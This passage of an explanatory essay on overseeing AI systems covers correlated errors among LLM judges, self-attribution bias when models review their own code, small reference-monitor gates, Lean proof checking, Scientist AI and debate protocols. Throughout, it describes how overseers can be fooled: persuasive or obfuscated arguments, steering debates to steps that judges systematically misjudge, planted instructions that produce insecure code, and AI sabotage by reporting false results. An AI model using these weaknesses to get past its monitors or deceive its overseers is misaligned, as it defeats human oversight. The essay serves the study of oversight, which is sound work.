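| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The models in the last row come from three different companies, yet they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict.

Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of that correlation. If the key were wrong on 4% of the pairs, judges that got those pairs right would all appear to make the same errors, and r would be about 0.48 even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues added random mistakes to the key and found that r barely changed, but they report this for the small open models. Those models make so many real mistakes that a few false ones have little effect on r, which isn't true of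 judges that are right 92% of the time.

Agreement among a panel is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how one sentence related to another, for example whether the first implied or contradicted the second. The answer key was the most common response among 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, their answer differed from the key 9% of the time. Some of the questions are matters of interpretation, so these differences are not necessarily errors.

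### Judging one's own work

The least distinct overseer is a model that judges its own work in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models by keeping an action the same and changing where it appeared. The action appeared in a new conversation as a user's submission, as the model's own earlier output followed by a request to rate it, or in a single reply where the model both wrote and rated it.

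One experiment used code changes that researchers could check by running the software's tests. When a model judged the changes in a new conversation, it had a 99% chance of rating a randomly chosen working change above a randomly chosen faulty one. That chance fell to 92% when the model rated its earlier output and 89% when it wrote and rated the code in one reply. The model's ratings rose more for faulty code than for working code, which made the two harder to tell apart. In another experiment, instructions planted in the files had led models to write insecure code. In one set-up, a model was five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared as the model's own work.

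Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias depended on the code appearing as the model's own turn in the conversation, and was strongest when the model had actually written it. A developer who tests an overseer only on code from elsewhere may therefore overestimate how well it will check its own code. Giving the model more room to reason did not reliably help, but moving the code to a new conversation avoids the problem. The tasks were short and simple, so the size of the effect in long working sessions is unknown.

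Self-preference is a different problem, in which a model favours its own output over someone else's. This can be harmless if the model's output is better. It can also come from familiarity: research summarised by Khullar and colleagues found that models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, which includes their own. Self-attribution bias is a difference between two verdicts on the same code, so neither quality nor style can explain it. Starting a new conversation fixes self-attribution bias, but the familiar style remains, and the model still won't recognise a fault it doesn't understand.

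### Records the system does not control

Before paying a supplier's invoice, a careful company compares it with its own purchase order, which lists what it agreed to buy, and a receipt from its warehouse, which lists what arrived. The supplier wrote neither of these, so it can't make the three documents match by writing a more convincing invoice. If the invoice is for 100 chairs and the warehouse counted 80, the clerk can refuse to pay without knowing anything about chairs.

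The shop can check its refund code in the same way. Its list of approved refunds is the order, the bank's record of payments is the receipt, and the model's report that everything works is the invoice. If a trial run sends two requests for one refund at the same time, the bank's record will show two payments where the shop approved one, so the overseer can catch the fault without understanding how it arises. The auto mode classifier relies on a similar separation, because the agent doesn't write the user's messages.

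This kind of check works only while the records stay separate. A warehouse clerk who takes bribes from the supplier can make a false invoice match the other records, and so can a model that can edit the payment log. A model that writes both the code and its tests controls two of the records. The trial must also include the right cases, because without simultaneous requests the bank's record would match. Matching records can't show that the order was sensible, so they won't help a shop that asked for the wrong refund policy.

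### When is a different overseer worth having?

One objection is that models from different companies learn from much of the same data by similar methods, so choosing an overseer from a different company may not add much independence. The evidence mostly supports this. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between the Gemini models. Kohli found a correlation of 0.39 for models from different families and 0.44 for models from the same family.

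A panel of judges from different companies can still cancel biases that point in different directions. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) found that some judges favoured long answers while others marked them down, so averaging across companies removed the effect. The system can also give less weight to judges that disagree with the rest. This is a good way to exclude a broken judge, but it could also discount the only judge that caught a mistake the others shared.

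The most independent models available may also be much weaker. Errors by leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07 in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, partly because checkers with very different error rates can't be highly correlated. For checkers that miss shares p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

At the average accuracies from that experiment, two of the three leading judges in the table's last row would both be wrong on about 4.8% of pairs. Replacing one of them with a small open model would lower that to about 3.6%, even though the small model alone is wrong on a third of pairs. But the two judges would then disagree on about 35% of pairs instead of 6%, and someone would have to settle those disagreements.

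So a weaker overseer can reduce false acceptances if the shop can tolerate more false rejections or do more human review. It is less useful if the shop decides by majority vote. In the experiment, a majority vote of the three leading models was right on 93.3% of pairs, while a panel of six leading and five small models was right on 91.5%. A checker can also be too weak to be worth having, as with the human testers who caught few of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier missed.

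The developer's own model is a reasonable first reviewer if it gets a new conversation and no explanation from the system. A developer might argue that this model knows the system best and has no capability gap to overcome. Khullar and colleagues' results give this some support, since a model that saw its own code in a new conversation separated working changes from faulty ones almost perfectly. However, the software's tests could detect those faults, and the experiment did not compare the model with a different one of equal ability. Adding a record of what the code did would probably help more than adding another copy of the model as a second reviewer. Who runs and pays for the review is a separate question from which model does it.

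Training can also make two overseers less independent than they were at the start. The correlations above come from ordinary questions and tasks, not from systems trained to satisfy the judges. If a system is rewarded only when both overseers approve, training favours wrong answers that persuade both over those that persuade only one. An overseer that takes no part in training avoids this pressure, unless the developer keeps adjusting the system until that overseer approves too.

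## Why should the overseer be simple, and what does simplicity cost?

Training can produce a wrong answer that persuades two different judges, but no wording will change the result of a program that only compares each payment with a list of approved refunds. A person can also read the whole program in a few minutes and see whether it works.

In AI safety, "simple" can also mean less capable than the system being checked. Researchers in AI control, which studies how to supervise an AI system that may be working against its supervisors, often use a weak model as the monitor. According to *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), they do this because such a model is too weak to pursue hidden goals of its own.

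That may be a good reason to trust the monitor's intentions, but it doesn't make the monitor hard to fool. A weak language model still reads prose, so a bad argument can persuade it, and GPT-5-nano was the easiest judge to sway in Suttle and Lillis's one-sided test. Weak models are also opaque, since even a small one contains a huge number of learned values, and nobody can work out what it will do by reading them. The security case for simplicity doesn't cover weak language models, because it applies only to mechanisms that people can inspect completely.

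### Small enough to check completely

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them would write and run their own programs, so the computer had to protect secret files from legitimate users. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. An outside authority decides what goes on the list.

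Anderson required that the mechanism run every time, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Without the third requirement, nobody could know that the mechanism works correctly in every case.

He then showed how GCOS III, a commercial system of the time, fell short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this protection was off for most of the work the operating system did on the program's behalf, such as reading a file. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism and would have to meet all three requirements itself. It and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which Anderson considered far too many to analyse completely. Testers had already broken into the system several times.

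Anderson thought such tests revealed a flaw when the team broke in but little when it failed, because the team may only have lacked skill or time. The same limit applies to Apollo Research's tests of the auto mode classifier. They cover only the attacks Apollo tried, and nobody can rule out others by reading through the classifier.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the size of a rule. A rule with ten yes-or-no conditions has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and a computer can test them all almost instantly. A rule with 50 conditions has about 1.1 quadrillion, which would take about 36 years to test at a million per second.

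By 1975 security engineers were calling this preference for small designs "economy of mechanism", and they had another argument for it. Users usually run into faults in ordinary software and complain. A fault in a security mechanism can go unnoticed, because people doing normal work never attempt the things it should block. Someone has to find the fault by reading the mechanism line by line, which is practical only if the mechanism is short.

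The shop could build a small reference monitor for its refunds, in the form of a payment gate between the refund code and the bank. For each payment, the gate would check that the refund is on the approved list, that the amount matches, and that the shop hasn't already paid it. It would then mark the refund as paid before releasing the money. The refund code must have no other route to the bank, and the model that writes the code must not be able to edit the gate.

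This gate would stop the double payment even if nobody found the fault in the 1,000-line change. But the gate could have the same fault if two requests could both pass the "not yet paid" check before either marked the refund as paid. It therefore has to check and mark the refund in one step that nothing can interrupt. A reviewer still has to understand simultaneous requests, but only has to check perhaps 30 lines for the problem.

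### Why checking can be easier than producing

The gate works because checking a payment is much easier than writing refund software. For many problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97, without knowing how someone found those numbers.

Proofs can work the same way if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Someone first translates the theorem into Lean. An AI system then searches for a proof by any method, including guesswork, and writes it out in Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the language, checks whether each step correctly applies a permitted rule to something already established, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

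Suppose, for illustration, that a proof takes 20 steps, with ten plausible choices at each step. There are 10²⁰ possible chains of steps to search, but the kernel has to check only the 20 steps in the chain it receives. The kernel can oversee a system that has far more mathematical knowledge because the system has to find the proof. If the proof is invalid, the kernel rejects it, however persuasive it is.

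This makes false acceptances rare. They can come from a bug in the kernel, or from a theorem whose Lean version doesn't mean what people think. Lean also lets authors leave gaps and add assumptions, so someone has to check the proof for both. False rejections are much more common, since the kernel can't accept a correct proof until someone has written it in Lean.

### What OpenAI's proofs settle

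On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts covered 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof.

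OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the results without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, considered seven relevant, and found only one with formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

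Where a Lean proof exists, people have much less to read. In August, OpenAI published 249 pages containing ten results with Lean proofs. A reader could check 12 formal statements instead of those pages, according to noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

The formal statements still need checking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has assembled 68 problems on which Lean can grade AI systems. When a proof passes, Epoch AI is confident in it only if the problem's statement in Lean is also correct. AI wrote 18 of the statements, and Epoch AI accepts that some may contain errors.

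Even when the statement is correct, the kernel checks only the Lean proof, not the proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* by giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. When they asked the model to turn this argument into Lean, it found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. The kernel was right to accept that proof, but anyone who took the result as a check on the original argument would have trusted a false one.

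Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. At one point the written paper gives a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The theorem therefore looks secure, but a mathematician who builds on an intermediate step in the paper may be relying on something the kernel never checked.

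The kernel isn't designed to answer every question about these manuscripts. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes that a Lean proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important. It also doesn't help people understand the result. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague couldn't follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

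### What a fixed rule leaves out

Mathematics suits simple overseers unusually well because mathematicians can often state exactly what they want to prove, whereas a shop would struggle to state everything it wants from its refund software.

Suppose the shop has installed the payment gate and added a test with two simultaneous requests. The model submits new code that pays every approved refund once, in the right amount, and passes every test. But the code sends the money to the customer's bank card even if the customer paid with a gift card. A thief could buy goods with stolen gift cards, return the goods and collect the refunds as cash. No test covers this because nobody thought of it, and the gate lets the refunds through because each one is on the approved list, matches the approved amount and hasn't been paid before.

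Someone who has dealt with shop fraud might notice the problem immediately, and the shop could then add a rule about gift cards. It could keep adding rules as new problems appear, but each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations to test. A gate that covered everything the shop cares about would be too large to inspect, so its designers have to choose the few failures that matter enough to justify a rule.

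The gate also depends on its list of approved refunds. If a dishonest employee adds a false refund to the list, the payment will match. Zanolini notes that checks comparing a payment with other records have the same limit, because a correctly formed payment that should never have existed passes all of them.

Training a model against a fixed rule can make the rule's gaps more harmful. Suppose the shop rewards its model for writing code that rarely triggers the gate. Code that makes refunds hard to claim would score well, because the gate has nothing to block when nobody requests a payment. The model would follow the rule and still make the shop worse. The gate couldn't prevent this, because it can stop bad payments but can't make the code issue good ones.

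Many judgments have no formal test. A fixed rule can't settle whether a refund policy is fair, whether a medical summary leaves out something the patient needs to know, or whether other programmers will be able to maintain the new code. A developer can train on something measurable instead, such as the length of the summary, but then Goodhart's law applies.

### An overseer that understands

The gift card fault is a good argument for a highly capable overseer instead of a simple one. A smaller or more secure gate would not have caught the fault, because catching it takes some knowledge of how people steal. The overseer of a system that can do almost anything may need equally broad knowledge. On this view, an overseer is dangerous because of its goals, so the solution is to build a highly capable one that has no goals of its own.

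*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a design called Scientist AI. A world model produces theories that explain the available observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train the system to explain and predict, not to please people or achieve results. To use it as an overseer, they would ask it how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the probability is above a set limit.

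The design also defends against persuasion. A Scientist AI would treat a statement in its data as something a person or program wrote, and look for the best explanation of why they wrote it. So it would give little weight to the confident explanation of the refund code if training that rewards sounding confident could account for it equally well.

Keeping several theories in play also makes the overseer more cautious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives a 95% probability to a theory on which the new code has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious loss, and a 5% probability to a theory on which the chance is 40%. The overall risk is:

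0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 2.1%

With a limit of 1%, this overseer would block the code. An overseer that relied only on the more likely theory would put the risk at 0.1% and approve the code. Bengio and colleagues expect that more computing power would bring a Scientist AI's probabilities closer to the ideal ones, so greater ability should make it safer. Greater ability would not necessarily make a system that learns from approval safer, because it can also help the system exploit a judge's mistakes.

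One serious objection is that a Scientist AI would probably be a large neural network, so it would fail Anderson's third requirement as badly as any other language model. Its developers could describe the goal-free predictor they meant to train, but they couldn't read the network to confirm that they had succeeded. Another is that the accuracy is promised only for an ideal version with unlimited computing power. A real one would make some mistakes, and a system trained against it could learn to produce the actions that the Scientist AI wrongly rates as harmless.

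People can also give a predictor some of an agent's powers by the way they use it. If a shop repeatedly asks a predictor which change to the shop's code would most increase profit, then automatically installs that change, the predictor and the shop's software together pursue a goal. Using the predictor only to estimate harm and block actions reduces this risk. But its answers still affect what happens, and an overseer that blocks too much can do damage.

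The specification problem also returns in a milder form, because someone still has to decide what counts as harm. A question in ordinary language, such as "could this help a thief?", covers far more cases than a fixed rule. But the shop can't easily check whether the overseer understands the question the way the shop does, especially when the overseer knows more.

The 2025 paper is a research plan, and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, the same year to pursue it. Experiments with ordinary language models are relevant to only part of the plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much harder than GPT-5-nano to talk out of a verdict, which gives some support to the idea that a judge needs to be capable. A judge may also need to be capable before debate can help it. But skilled advocates still swayed the capable judges, and leading models still share many mistakes. None of these models had the training that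 Bengio and colleagues propose, so we can't tell from these results whether a capable overseer without goals would do better.

### Simple limits on a capable judge

The shop can use both a gate that can't recognize theft and a judge that arguments can sway, and require both to approve each payment. The gate would enforce the few rules the shop can state exactly, and the judge would look for problems such as the gift card fault. The judge could block a payment that the gate would allow, but it couldn't release one that the gate had blocked.

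In this arrangement, the gate limits the damage from a bad verdict. Suppose the gate also caps refunds at £2,000 a day, and the shop checks its accounts every three days. If the judge approved every fraudulent refund in that time, the shop would lose at most £6,000. This limit doesn't depend on the judge's error rate, which would be hard to measure and could change whenever the overseen system learns a new way to persuade the judge. However, on a busy day the cap would make some honest customers wait for their money.

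A gate that lists what it permits is safer than one that lists what it forbids, although it produces more false rejections. If someone leaves a legitimate kind of refund off a list of permitted payments, the gate blocks it, and a customer soon complains. But if a list of forbidden payments omits a kind of fraud, the gate lets it through and perhaps nobody notices.

Some experimental evidence supports combining fixed rules with judges. Zanolini found that adding a rule engine to a panel of 12 small language models made it possible to design an approval rule that withstood every measured attack without blocking correct payments. A rule engine is a program that compares fields in records and is unaffected by persuasion. Payments are a favourable case because companies already keep records that a program can compare.

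A similar division of labour is possible in mathematics. The kernel can reject any Lean proof with an invalid step, and a mathematician who likes the proof can't overrule the kernel. For the proofs that pass, mathematicians can then decide whether the formal statement matches the theorem, whether the written argument holds up, and whether the result matters.

These limits hold only if the judge can't change them. On a busy day the refund system might ask for a higher cap and give a convincing reason. If the judge can grant the request, a false explanation that persuades the judge also raises the cap. The shop would do better to send such requests to a person who can check the returned goods and the bank's records, and to keep the old cap until that person answers.

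## How is debate meant to favour the truth?

The person who decides whether to raise the cap may have to weigh an argument from an AI system with more knowledge than they have. Debate adds a second, equally capable system that is rewarded for showing what is wrong with the argument. The person no longer has to find the flaw alone, but still has to recognise it when the second system points it out.

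*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and the two can't both benefit from misleading the judge. After training, developers can use the system's answers without running a debate, because training should have made false answers rare.

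Irving and colleagues base their debate proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system that gives a false answer will usually lose to an equally capable opponent, and training will make such answers less common. They acknowledge that rewarding a system for winning over a judge sounds like training it to deceive, and they present their claim as something to test, since it may hold for some questions and judges but not for others.

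"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after the passport objection would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. The debate should end only when neither side can say anything more that would change the judge's mind.

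The debaters in this example never mention Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. They follow one line of argument out of a huge number, but if both are strong, that line is evidence about the rest, because either debater would have chosen a better line if one existed. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't evaluate a professional's moves but can tell who won by counting the final score.

A debater can therefore win by refuting a single point, even if the opponent made ten. Judges may find this strange, and it works poorly for conclusions that depend on many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

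### Ten rounds to settle 1,024 steps

Suppose the shop pays 1,024 refunds from an account that starts the day with £10,000, and two debaters disagree about the closing balance. The proposer says it is £3,200, and the critic says it is £3,150. The judge can check any one refund against the bank's records but doesn't have time to check them all.

The proposer must first state the balance after refund 512, and says £6,700. The critic accepts this figure, so the mistake must be in the second half of the day, and the proposer must next state the balance after refund 768. If the critic had disputed the figure, the debate would have moved to the first half instead. Each round halves the disputed stretch, which starts at 1,024 refunds, so after ten rounds only refund 803 is left. The proposer has claimed that the balance was £4,760 both before and after it, but the bank's record shows a refund of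 £50, so the judge rules for the critic.

A critic who knows the true balances can always expose a false total through this process. The opening balance is right and the closing one is wrong, so whatever midpoint the proposer gives, at least one half begins with a correct balance and ends with a false one. The critic picks that half each time. If the proposer's total and midpoints are all true, every half is correct and the critic has no error to expose. A calculation with about a million steps would take 20 rounds, and one with a billion would take 30.

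The judge still needs records that the debaters can't change. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate a coin toss if the judge never sees the coin.

### What the complexity result promises

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A method counts as efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. An efficient judge working alone can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI system supplies answers for the judge to check, the judge can handle a class called NP, which includes finding the factors of 8,051 and much larger numbers.

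Irving and colleagues show that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. This class includes working out perfect play in any game with a polynomial limit on the number of moves. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

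To see why debate reaches this far, let q be the question, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on the debaters' alternating statements, and H the judge's rule, which gives 1 if the first debater wins. The first debater can always win if:

there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ such that … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

An older theorem shows that any yes-or-no question in PSPACE can take this form, with an efficient H and a polynomial number of statements. The first debater then has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is yes. So a judge with little time can get correct answers to questions that are far too hard to solve alone, or even to check with the help of a single system.

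The result assumes that:

- both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly;
- the judge applies the rule H without mistakes;
- someone has found a rule H that fits the question;
- the debate can run for as many rounds as the question needs.

The theoretical argument for debate also shows only that winning strategies exist, not that training will find them. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one starts lying again and wins. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should put learning at its centre.

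A dishonest debater can also exploit chance. If each step of a simulation is partly random, the debater can choose outcomes that are individually plausible but extremely improbable together, and checking a single step won't reveal this. Irving and colleagues left that problem open. They also called their complexity results analogies, because they didn't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

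### Flaws that neither debater can find

The refund debate works because the critic can calculate every balance. Suppose instead that the proposer defends the 1,000-line code change by claiming that each line is safe. The critic has good reason to think that a change this large contains a fault, but can't locate it. If one line is faulty and the critic has to dispute a line at random, the judge will find nothing wrong 999 times out of 1,000, so the critic will almost always lose despite being right about the change.

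This is the obfuscated arguments problem. The proposer doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, so such an argument can be easy to produce but practically impossible to refute. The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting long arguments, because a correct argument with 1,000 sound steps looks the same as a flawed one. The judge also can't side with any critic who insists there must be a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest critic could say that about any argument.

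The problem came up in practice before anyone had a theory to deal with it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, cites OpenAI studies with human participants in which malicious debaters could win by using ambiguous language or obfuscated arguments. The PSPACE result avoids the problem only by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which would let the critic find the faulty line.

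Irving and colleagues recommend that debaters be equally strong, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Two copies of one model are equally strong, but they probably share blind spots, and a fault that neither notices may never come up in the debate.

### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. Its protocols are doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge need only polynomial time. The debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward, even if its opponent has far more time to compute.

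These protocols treat a task as a calculation that sometimes relies on a person's judgment. For example, the task might be to count how many of 10,000 customer complaints a person would consider justified. The debaters predict the person's judgments, and the person has to rule only on a complaint where the debaters disagree.

The honest debater must be able to carry out the whole calculation. It can do this when counting complaints, but not when looking for a fault that no available method can find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the protocols as provably correct for limited classes of problems, and says they left in doubt the original hope of breaking very complex problems into simpler ones.

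*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem by replacing the critic with an estimator. The prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then has to show that an estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

For the refund code, the estimator could give each line a 99.9% chance of being safe. If faults in different lines are independent, the chance that all 1,000 lines are safe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so these estimates fit the estimator's view that the change is probably faulty. A prover that doesn't know where the fault is can't show that any estimate is badly wrong, so the estimator can win without finding the fault.

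The guarantee holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't greatly change the conclusion. As *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the result, an honest debater can then win with computing resources comparable to its opponent's. The line-by-line argument is very unstable, because raising each estimate from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the chance that the whole change is safe from 37% to 90%.

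So a prover with good code may also lose if this is its only argument. It needs an argument that still holds despite a few mistakes, for example one that supports each smaller claim with several pieces of evidence and goes with the majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this can produce stability if the pieces of evidence are independent, but they accept that their protocol can't verify independence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines what happens when the evidence isn't independent. It is a forum post, and its author says no specialist has checked it.

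The concern is reasonable even without the post's mathematics, because if one model writes three tests for a line of code, all three may miss the same case. UK AISI lists independence of evidence among its open research problems and notes that the evidence often comes from the AI systems themselves.

### How much of a debate must the judge read?

A debate could be sound and still too long for anyone to judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no facts, that a judge must read to decide correctly. The debaters can write as much as they like, since the measure counts only what the judge reads.

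Their main tool is cross-examination, which goes back to work at OpenAI in 2019 that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. In the 2026 version, the proposer writes out every intermediate result of a calculation, and the critic points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. If the calculation consists of s simple operations that each turn two bits into one, the judge needs to read at most:

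log₂ s + 3 bits

The judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which operation the critic chose, then looks up that operation's two inputs and output. With 1,024 operations, that comes to 10 + 3 = 13 bits. The first ten serve the same purpose as the ten choices between halves in the refund debate, but the critic can make all ten choices at once because the proposer has already written everything down.

The paper proves that, for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. It gives a figure of about 20 bits for a question a million bits long, however complex the problem, but this is better understood as the minimum when the answer depends on every bit of the question. The formula allows 43 bits for a calculation with a trillion operations, which is still tiny compared with the calculation.

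However, the number of bits doesn't measure human effort, since a disputed step in unfamiliar mathematics might take a person days to understand even if it takes only three bits to write down. The proof also again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic can always find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds when the debaters' computing power is limited, and whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

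### When the judge is wrong

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that most formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining the correct answer. The guarantee is that debate will produce the answer the judge would have reached by doing the whole calculation. If the judge holds a mistaken belief that affects the calculation, a debate can meet this guarantee and still produce a wrong answer.

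Random mistakes are the easier kind to deal with. A tired judge may misread a figure that they would read correctly another day, but a second judge will probably not misread the same one. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³) and exactly two in another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such judges, the majority is right about 94% of the time.

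Suppose instead that one judge always misjudges the same 1% of steps, perhaps refunds that the bank processes just after midnight. This judge would be 99% accurate on randomly chosen steps. But a 1,024-step calculation would contain about ten such steps, and a dishonest proposer could put its false figure at one of them. The critic would correctly narrow the dispute to that step, and the judge would approve it. Running the debate again would give the same result.

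A dishonest critic can exploit the same weakness against an honest proposer by steering the debate to a correct step that the judge wrongly rejects. A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will do in a debate, because the debaters influence which step it sees. Even if the judge misjudged only one step in a thousand, a 1,024-step calculation would have about a 64% chance of containing at least one misjudged step, assuming the errors are independent.

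This is a form of judge hacking, and the zero-sum reward encourages it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think it is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. The 2018 paper had already raised the possibility that a proposer might open with a falsehood the judge believes, and no reply would change the judge's mind. It suggested using several judges, training them, or giving more weight to the better ones.

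Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, analysed the problem in 2026 with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites their analysis as showing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. In the abstract of his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris calls juries a partial remedy, because they help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but voting can amplify a bias that jurors share.

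Both effects follow from how majority votes work. Suppose each juror misjudges 1% of steps, independently of the others. A majority of three would then misjudge about 0.03% of steps. The chance that a 1,024-step calculation contains a step that fools the majority falls from near certainty with one juror to about 26% with three and 1% with five. If the same steps fool every juror, adding jurors does not reduce this chance.

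Voting makes errors more likely on questions that most jurors tend to get wrong. If each juror has a 60% chance of getting a question wrong, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of nine is wrong 73% of the time. A dishonest debater would look for these questions. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris's group considers it crucial to test juries on the worst claims a debater could steer them to, not just on average ones. Longer calculations also contain more such claims. With a million steps, at least one would almost certainly fool a majority of even the five independent jurors.

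A jury therefore helps more when its members make different mistakes, but leading AI models share many of theirs. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges and found that the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Voudouris and his colleagues leave open how diverse a jury should be, whether its members should deliberate, how to use their stated confidence, and whether to mix people with AI systems.

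Another approach is to design the debate to tolerate limited human error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) discusses ways to do this, given a bound ε on how often people answer wrongly. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when many questions have no independent source of truth. This is a serious difficulty because a judge's error rate on questions with known answers may not carry over to the questions debate is meant for.

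### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer would use debate to train the system to be honest, then continue the training while the system is in use. The argument needs four claims to be true:

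1. The system has become good at the debate game.
2. Doing well in the debate game means that the system is mostly honest.
3. The system won't become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some mistakes.

The link between debating well and being honest depends most directly on the judge. It fails if debaters can win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors, or if flaws stay hidden in long arguments. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to address hidden flaws, so it also needs that method's stability condition to hold.

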